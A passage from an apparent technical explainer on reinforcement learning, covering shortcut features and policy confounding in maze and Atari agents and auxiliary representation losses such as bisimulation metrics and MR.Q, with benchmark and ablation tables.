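or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in those states that π visits and that share the kept values. The do-operator, which comes from causal inference, means setting the kept variables from outside, so the right side covers every state with those values, including those that π never visits. If Φ keeps only the location, the reward at the green goal is 1 on the left side. On the right side it can be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

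A representation that satisfies bisimulation only on the states a policy π visits can need fewer variables than one that satisfies it everywhere. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever it needs fewer, π confounds the representation. Such a representation can also contain variables irrelevant to the task. For example, if an agent always starts in the same place and follows the same route in a deterministic world, the number of steps taken determines where it is, so the network can choose its actions from the step count.

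Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives numbers for a similar task. The agent walks along a corridor of seven cells, where it has to pick up a key near one end and open a door at the other. Its input shows its location and whether it has the key. In the last cell, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. A learner that uses only the location has to give both cases one value, which settles at their average, weighted by how often each occurs:

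| Probability of the best action at each step | Visits to the last cell with the key | Learned value of moving right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.832 | 0.140 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

This is aliasing, except that the network itself merges the states with and without the key. As the agent improves, ignoring the key adds less to the training error, while the value for arriving without the key moves further from the correct 0.

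### Replay, exploration and noise

Suau and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on the maze, the key task and a third grid in which the usual route never leaves the top row. They ran each setting ten times and tested the agents in altered versions that forced them off their usual route. PPO's test score rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN did well in both the original and altered versions long after it had found the best policy, because its replay buffer still contained experience from many earlier policies.

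DQN's advantage depended on how varied the experience in its replay buffer was. When the buffer held 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN's test score in the maze also fell. Keeping the exploration rate at 0.1, instead of letting it drop to zero, prevented this even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze but was not enough in the key task.

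Off-policy learning does not by itself stop an agent from relying on the wrong features. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a task whose reward depends on one state variable, while a second variable only correlates with it. SAC, an off-policy method, learned to rely on the second variable and did worse when the experimenters set that variable themselves.

According to Suau's 2025 paper, it also matters whether a method like PPO weights each change to its policy by the action's value or by its **advantage**, the action's value minus the average value of the situation. With raw values, moving right without the key has a weight of 0, so the mistake produces no correction. With advantages, if the agent acts at random, the mistake has a weight of −0.695 and moving right with the key has a weight of 0.305, so the rare mistake counts more than twice as much as the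 common success.

Agents trained on advantages passed the off-route tests in all three tasks, while agents trained on raw values did poorly. PPO normally uses advantages, but most implementations rescale them within each batch, which removes this effect. Suau suggests that the rescaling is why PPO failed in the 2023 experiments. The argument depends on the action values coming at least partly from observed returns, so it does not apply to a DQN, whose values come from the same network that drops the key.

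### Pong agents that follow the opponent

An agent can also learn a shortcut that comes from the game itself. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions a person can read. A small network learns to play from a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between the player and the ball, and a decision tree then imitates the network. In Pong, the tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%.

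Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary image-based ones dropped to the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped similarly. Maps of which pixels influenced the image-based agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so they did not reveal the problem.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that a strong Pong agent paid little attention to anything but its own paddle as the ball approached, and attributed this to the game's predictability. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra cue and generalise poorly.

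Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable signal than the ball. Flicker probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same flaw in a network that received the ball's velocity and the positions of the ball and both paddles as numbers.

The opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so this shortcut does not come from policy confounding. Replay does not help, because experience from older policies contains the same correlation.

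### Altered Atari games

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a set of altered Atari games, made by overwriting cells of the console's memory during play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six algorithms on 17 games and about 30 altered versions, most of them easier than the originals. The algorithms were DQN, C51, two newer variants of DQN, PPO, and IMPALA, which trains a policy and a value estimate on experience from many parallel copies of a game. The agents trained only on the original games. These are some of their scores before and after the change:

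| Game and change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

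All six algorithms did much worse on the altered games overall. IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert human players, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues examined most closely. They suggest that IMPALA's training method explains its robustness, but it also used a more complex network than the others, so the cause is unclear. In Breakout, red bricks made little difference to DQN and PPO, but a red paddle and ball ruined their play.

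More than 120 people, none selected for gaming skill, played the same 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. People scored much higher on the altered version in 11 games and clearly higher in two more. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. The agents' scores fell far more than people's in Ms. Pac-Man. People always played the altered version last, so extra practice may explain part of their gains, but it cannot explain why the agents' scores fell so far.

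The shortcuts do not depend on the original console software. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which let them change rules and layouts that memory edits cannot change. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, and their scores again dropped in most modified versions. Agents also found the same shortcuts as in the original software, for example in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

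### Inputs made of objects

If a network relies on colours or backgrounds, one remedy is to give it a list of objects instead of an image. Blüml and colleagues trained several object-based agents with PPO and compared them with an image-based one. Changes of colour had very little effect on the object-based agents, and the decision-tree agents lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of 15 games. Most changes to gameplay still caused large drops.

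In Boxing, one agent received images showing only the game's objects, while another received the full images. When the agent's boxer was changed to red, the object-based agent's score fell from 94 to 80, and the image-based agent's fell from 99 to −1. When the two boxers swapped positions, however, the object-based agent scored −53 and the image-based agent scored 57. Removing the background made the agent less sensitive to the color change but more sensitive to the position change.

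The Pong agents that revealed the shortcut already received objects as input, so using objects did not remove it either. Deleting the opponent from the list of objects did, and the agent then learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. This fix requires someone to know which input is misleading.

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtracted the player's position from every object's position in the input. In the game Asterix, the agent should respond the same way to a cauldron five units to the player's right wherever the player is on the screen. With screen coordinates, the input differs from place to place, so the agent has to learn that response many times. Subtracting the player's position makes these inputs identical.

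They trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on two kinds of change, using ten games for each. One moved the whole picture slightly, and the other used altered games from the HackAtari collection. The networks for object lists were either fully connected or transformers, which process each object separately and learn how much each one should influence the others. The table shows how much of their score the agents lost:

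| Input | Picture moved | Altered games |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Screen coordinates, fully connected network | 44% | 62% |
| Screen coordinates, transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Coordinates relative to the player, fully connected network | 5% | 7% |
| Coordinates relative to the player, transformer | 1% | 4% |

The losses in the first column had to be small, because moving everything by the same amount leaves relative positions unchanged. In the second column, the pixel-based agent lost 7%, far less than PPO did in the 2025 tests. The two studies used different games, changes, training lengths and measures of loss, so neither figure is a general estimate of how fragile such agents are.

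Relative coordinates also work only if the designer picks the right reference object. In a game of tag, agents caught their target 22.4 times per episode when positions were relative to the player, compared with 1.8 times with ordinary coordinates. They caught it 1.4 times when positions were relative to a fixed landmark and 0.7 times when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object. In Pong, coordinates relative to the player still include the opponent's paddle, so the agent can still use it as a shortcut.

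### Whether a changed game is a different task

One objection to all these tests is that Q* is defined for a particular decision process. Altering a game creates a new process, so an agent that learned the old one has made no mistake if its values do not fit the new one.

Blüml and colleagues reply that earlier tests mostly made games harder, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty. Their own changes mostly make the games easier, and people who had learned the original coped well. This addresses the objection about difficulty, but the comparison with people is not entirely fair. People already know that balls bounce and that an object's colour rarely matters, whereas the agent learns only from the screen and the score. In ordinary Pong, following the ball and following the opponent's paddle fit that experience almost equally well.

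Suau and colleagues have a stronger reply, because their altered mazes only force the agent onto routes that were possible in the original. They describe a robot that fetches coffee by a corridor and makes copies in a printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room but comes back with copies, though its task is the same. The original process already has a Q* value for being in the printer room on the way to the coffee machine, so an agent that turns back with copies has that value wrong.

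The Pong test is different because, in the original game, the opponent practically never stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. Training therefore provides almost no information about the right values in that situation. The agent's collapse in the test shows which feature it uses, but is weaker evidence that its values were wrong for the game it learned.

### Wrong values or missing experience

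An agent can also play poorly outside its usual path because it lacks relevant experience or because its reward was badly chosen. Knowing which repairs worked helps to distinguish these causes.

In the Frozen T-Maze, a larger buffer fixed the problem without any change to the network or the task, so the cause was the data the agent trained on. The agent had tried other routes early in training, which rules out a failure to explore. Suau and colleagues checked this with PPO by swapping the signal in the agent's memory and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. The signal's influence became strong in one cell near the goal, then weakened as training continued, so the network had learned the right feature and lost it. A full table would have kept what it learned, because its entries for abandoned routes stop changing.

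In Pong, removing one input was enough for agents to learn to follow the ball, with no change to the reward or to exploration. Ordinary play therefore provides enough experience to learn this, and the problem is which input the network uses. The agents in that experiment used PPO, so it is direct evidence about a policy network. DQN's scores dropped in the same way, but these studies did not compare its action values with the true ones, so the evidence about those values is indirect.

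Agents fail differently in Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. Their values for punching may be accurate. When the monkeys disappear, the agent cannot earn points on the bottom floor and has little experience of climbing. In the 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues got their agent to complete the level by adding a reward for moving closer to the joey. A better representation alone would not have changed which behaviour earned more points.

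## Training the representation on more than the value error

In the Frozen T-Maze, the network dropped the signal once it could fit its value targets without it. A deep Q-network trains its features only on the value error, so the features can lose information that the current targets don't require. Rare rewards make this worse, because early in training a network that outputs zero everywhere fits almost all its targets. If one step in 1,000 pays a reward, only about 3% of batches of 32 steps contain one.

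An **auxiliary loss** trains the network on another task while it learns the action values. The agent observes what happens after every step, even when it receives no reward, so a prediction task can train the features on all of its experience. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add that the reward and next state give a training signal that comes from the task itself, while value targets keep changing as the agent learns. Most of these methods use an encoder, a network that turns the observation into a list of features, and further layers compute the values from those features.

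### Predicting the next features

In **self-prediction**, a second network P, the predictor, takes the features φ(s) and the action a and tries to predict the features of the next state. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome:

‖P(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Predicting the next state's features is easier than predicting the next image, because the features can leave out details of the picture. But the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it can bring the loss to zero by giving every state the same features. This failure, known as collapse, would give the agent the same action values in every state.

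Suppose the state is a number x, either 1 or −1, that stays the same with probability 0.8 and flips otherwise. The representation has one feature, w·x, and the predictor multiplies it by p to predict the next state's feature. The next state is 0.6 times the current one on average, so the best p is 0.6. Because the flips are random, this still leaves an average squared error of 0.64w², which only a smaller w can reduce. If training adjusts w in both the prediction and the target with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.872. After 50 updates, w has fallen from 1 to about 0.001.

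A **stopped gradient** treats φ(s′) as a fixed number, as Q-learning does with its targets. The slope with respect to w is then proportional to p(p − 0.6), which is zero at p = 0.6, so w stays at 1. This works only if the predictor learns fast enough to track the encoder. At p = 1, for example, w would still shrink. In a 2023 theoretical analysis, Tang and colleagues identified the stopped gradient and a fast-learning predictor as crucial to avoiding collapse.

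Computing φ(s′) with a **target encoder**, an older copy of the encoder, has a similar effect. Constant features still give a loss of zero, and if w starts at 0 it stays there. These methods only stop training from drifting towards that solution.

### Matching distances to rewards and next states

Exact bisimulation either merges two states or keeps them apart. A **bisimulation metric** measures how different they are, by adding the difference in their rewards to γ times the distance between their next states. Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Amy Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, trains an encoder so that distances between features match this measure. For a pair of states i and j, the loss is

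( ‖φ(sᵢ) − φ(sⱼ)‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · D(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ) )²

where D is the distance between the next features that a learned model predicts for the two states.

In the two-room example, if the agent always takes, the features of rooms 1 and 2 should be |10 − 2| = 8 apart, since both episodes then end. Red and blue copies of the same room should be 0 apart, so the features don't encode colour. Under the policy that the metric compares, states at distance d have values within d of each other, because the values of two states differ by at most the reward difference plus γ times the difference between the next states' values.

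Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that choosing that policy is difficult. Requiring agreement under every policy constrains the features for behaviour the agent may never show, but if agreement is required only under the current policy, the distances go out of date as the agent learns. They also warn that these methods may struggle when rewards are sparse.

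If every reward so far is 0, the reward term is 0, and each distance should equal 0.9 times the distance one step later. Distances that start at 1 and shrink by this factor in each round of training fall to about 0.005 after 50 rounds. A stopped gradient does not prevent this collapse, because zero distance is the correct solution when there are no rewards. The loss therefore merges all states when the agent most needs to tell them apart to find a reward.

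A fixed dataset causes a different problem because it may lack some actions. Suppose it contains a red and a blue copy of room 1, and the recorded agent always chose "take" in the red copy and "leave" in the blue one. The rewards are 10 and 0, so the loss pushes the representations of two rooms that differ only in color 10 apart. If the agent always chose "leave" in both room 1 and room 2, both rewards are 0 and the loss merges the rooms, although "take" gives 10 in room 1 and 2 in room 2. An agent that kept acting could try the missing actions. Zang and colleagues reported in 2023 that missing transitions are particularly harmful to bisimulation methods that learn from fixed data.

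Botteghi, Obbink and colleagues (2020), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Reward-shaped Priors*, trained an encoder on four hand-written losses for a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, then ran Double DQN on the encoder's output. One of the losses pushes apart the features of any two situations with different rewards. Its penalty is 1 when the features are identical and about 0.02 when they are 2 apart. They updated the encoder only after a set number of episodes because frequent updates made learning unstable. Even then, the agent's return could drop just after each update, since the Q-network's inputs had suddenly changed.

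### Predicting actions and recognising real transitions

Allen and colleagues' method doesn't need rewards or a prediction of the next features. It aims to make the features satisfy the Markov condition, so that the current features contain as much information about the underlying state as the whole history of features and actions.

Their example has two outer states, A and C, and two middle states that an encoder merges into B. One action leads from A into one middle state and from C into the other, and a second action leads back out the way the agent came. With random behaviour, an agent that leaves B ends up in A half the time. If it remembers that it came from A, it knows it will return there, so B by itself is not Markov. Allen and colleagues prove that features satisfy the Markov condition if the following hold for every policy that depends only on the features:

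- **Inverse model.** The features of two consecutive states give the same probabilities for the action between them as the states themselves do.
- **Density ratio.** Knowing the current features makes a particular next state more or less likely than it is overall. The next state's features must become more or less likely by the same factor.

The merged state B meets the inverse-model condition because only one action can cause each move between groups. It fails the density-ratio condition because the agent can reach only one of the middle states from A. That state accounts for half of all visits to B, so its ratio is twice B's, and the other middle state's ratio is 0.

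An encoder can be trained on these conditions with two networks. The first predicts the action from the features of two consecutive states. The second learns to tell real consecutive pairs of states from shuffled ones, using a **contrastive loss**. With equal numbers of real and shuffled pairs, a probability of 0.8 that a pair is real corresponds to a density ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Constant features can't do well at either task. With four equally common actions, the first network would be right a quarter of the time and the second half the time. An optional third loss penalises consecutive states whose features are too far apart.

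The objective affects which irrelevant details the features keep. A clock on the screen, for example, helps predict the next features and recognise consecutive frames, so self-prediction and the contrastive loss can both preserve it. The clock does not help predict the action, and a bisimulation metric assigns distance 0 to two states that differ only in the clock.

Allen and colleagues first tested their method in a 6 by 6 grid that the agent saw only as noisy images. They trained the encoder on random moves without rewards, froze it, and trained DQN on its output of two numbers. DQN learned as well from this output as from the true coordinates, and much better than from the images. An encoder trained only to predict actions did equally well, so this task did not show a benefit from the contrastive loss. Training with the contrastive loss alone often failed to converge.

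### Data augmentation

**Data augmentation** changes the training images instead of the loss. It randomly shifts or crops each image but keeps the same value target, so the network learns to assign the same values to a Pong screen and a copy shifted by two pixels. The designer has to know which changes are harmless, because some remove information the agent needs, as randomly changing colours would in the Frozen T-Maze.

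In their second experiment, Allen and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies from images. They added their losses to SAC with data augmentation, a strong baseline. The new agent learned faster than the baseline on four tasks and slower on one, but usually reached about the same final score. It compared more favourably with two bisimulation methods.

### MR.Q

MR.Q, short for "Model-based Representations for Q-learning", is Fujimoto and colleagues' method. It trains the features entirely on predictions about the task and then learns values from them. One encoder turns the observation into 512 state features, and another combines these with the action into 512 state-action features. A single linear layer reads three predictions from the state-action features:

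1. the next state's features, which a target encoder computes from the real next observation;
2. the reward, as a classification over 65 bins with wider spacing for larger rewards;
3. whether the episode ends.

The encoder makes these predictions five steps ahead, starting from a real observation, using the recorded actions, and feeding its own predicted features back in at each step. The loss for the next features has a weight of 1, and the other two losses each have a weight of 0.1. The value error never changes the encoder.

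A policy network chooses actions from the state features because some tasks have continuous actions. Two value networks read the state-action features, and their training target adds up three observed rewards and then uses the lower of the two networks' estimates to limit overestimation. The encoder trains in blocks, once every 250 steps, so its features stay fixed between blocks and the value networks' inputs don't change constantly.

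The design comes from a result about linear features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the state-action features z, with weights w_r, and a matrix W turns z into the next step's features under a fixed policy. The value is then linear too:

Q = z · (w_r + γ·W·w_r + γ²·W²·w_r + …)

With one feature equal to 1, a reward weight of 2 and W = 0.5, the rewards are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. At γ = 0.9 the value is 2/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 3.64. Fujimoto and colleagues show that ordinary semi-gradient learning on these features has the same solution, even if the predictions are imperfect. They also bound its error by

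(reward error + largest value weight × next-feature error) / (1 − γ)

so better predictions guarantee better values, although at γ = 0.99 the guarantee multiplies the prediction errors by 100.

MR.Q departs from this theory in three ways. It predicts state features instead of state-action features, so the target does not depend on the policy's next action. It uses a target encoder to avoid collapse, and it replaces the linear value function with a network. A nonlinear value function can still be exact if the features predict rewards and next features perfectly, a condition based on MDP homomorphisms.

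### Benchmark results and ablations

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 tasks with the same settings for all of them. TD7 and DrQ-v2 learn values for continuous actions. TD7 also learns features by self-prediction, and DrQ-v2 uses data augmentation. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model. The table gives interquartile means.

| Benchmark | MR.Q | Strong specialised method | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
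|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 locomotion tasks (score of TD3, an older method = 1) | 1.50 | 1.54 (TD7) | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 28 control tasks, numerical input (out of 1,000) | 907 | 612 (TD7) | 868 | 577 |
| The same 28 tasks from images | 692 | 545 (DrQ-v2) | 501 | 452 |
| 57 Atari games, 10 million frames (human = 1) | 0.90 | 0.61 (Rainbow) | – | 1.46 |

On the Atari games, DQN scored 0.17 and DreamerV3 scored highest, using a network 40 times as large as MR.Q's. No method was best on all four benchmarks, but MR.Q was first or second on each.

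Fujimoto and colleagues then changed one part of MR.Q at a time. These are the changes in its average score, in the same units:

| Change | Locomotion | Control, numbers | Control, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder on the value error only | −0.56 | −190 | −70 | −0.78 |
| Let training change the prediction target too | −0.53 | −350 | −150 | −0.86 |
| Linear value function | −1.17 | −580 | −410 | −1.35 |
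| Squared error for rewards instead of bins | +0.10 | −60 | −50 | −0.79 |
| Predict only one step ahead | +0.07 | −10 | −40 | −0.33 |

The first row shows plain end-to-end learning, which did worse on all four benchmarks. The gap was smallest on control from images, although one might expect help with learning features to matter most there. On three of the four benchmarks, removing the target encoder hurt performance more than removing the predictive losses, so an auxiliary loss that makes the representation prone to collapse can be worse than no auxiliary loss.

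The linear theory was useful for choosing what to predict, but it does not explain why MR.Q works. When Fujimoto and colleagues undid all three of MR.Q's departures from the theory at once, the agent learned almost nothing, and its average locomotion score fell by 1.47, from about 1.46.

### Which prediction matters

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, used MR.Q to steer a simulated spacecraft with flaps and thrusters as it fell from an altitude of 93 km to 10 km. MR.Q outperformed an industry-standard controller under normal conditions without any tuning for the task. They then switched off parts of the encoder's loss:

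| Encoder losses in use | Return |
|---|---|
| All three | 10,492 |
| No reward loss | 10,455 |
| No next-feature loss | 10,630 |
| None | 2,987 |

Dropping either loss made no measurable difference, since the first three rows differ by less than the variation between test episodes. Dropping all the losses reduced the return by over 70%. MR.Q doesn't train the encoder on the value error, so with no other losses the encoder kept its random initial weights. The last row therefore shows the result of using random features, not of end-to-end learning. Both partial versions also kept the loss for predicting the end of the episode.

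The two losses probably overlap in this task. The reward at each step depends mostly on how far the craft's angles are from their targets, so features that predict it five steps ahead have to include those angles and how they change, even without a loss on the next features. This may not hold when rewards are rare, as Fabisch and colleagues note. The results also come from a single training run per setting. Good features were not enough by themselves, since the return fell to 3,184 when the value targets used one real reward instead of three.

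### Larger networks

A larger network is a simpler way to get richer features, but it doesn't always help. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with networks of four sizes on two simulated bodies. Without predictive losses, larger networks gave almost no improvement on one body and sometimes did worse on the other. Adding the losses raised PPO's scores at every network size.

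They also trained single agents on many tasks at once, with each task described in words. MR.Q beat a version of TD3 without an encoder in three of four groups of tasks and tied in the fourth. In two of the groups, it took 89 and 66 directions to describe 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features, compared with 21 and 15 without the encoder. MR.Q also had fewer dormant units. But removing the encoder removes both its layers and its losses, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the predictions.

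TD3 without an encoder also matched or beat Newt, a method that plans with a large learned model, in all four groups. In a test on 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt at first, scoring 0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished at about the same level. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of learning a model comes from the features it produces rather than from planning with it.

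Experiments that added planning to MR.Q support this view only in part. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) let MR.Q use its predictor to compare action sequences before each move. This lowered its scores, although the same procedure helped TD-MPC2, whose model was about as accurate. Unlike MR.Q, TD-MPC2 also trains its features on the value error, but Chang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to overestimation: as in offline learning, the search picks actions whose values the networks overestimate. Using the lowest estimate from a larger set of value networks made planning useful.

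### Where extra objectives do not help

Predictive losses can train features before the agent has found any reward, but they don't help it find reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, MR.Q scored 50 points, compared with 1,310 for DreamerV3 and 4,753 for a human player. In Private Eye, it scored 100, compared with 69,571 for the human. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q is not equipped for tasks with hard exploration or non-Markov observations.

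Richer features do not always make up for a difficult input. On three tasks that involved controlling a simulated human body from images, no method in the comparison scored above 7 out of 1,000. MR.Q scored between 200 and 868 on the same tasks when it received the body's measurements as numbers.
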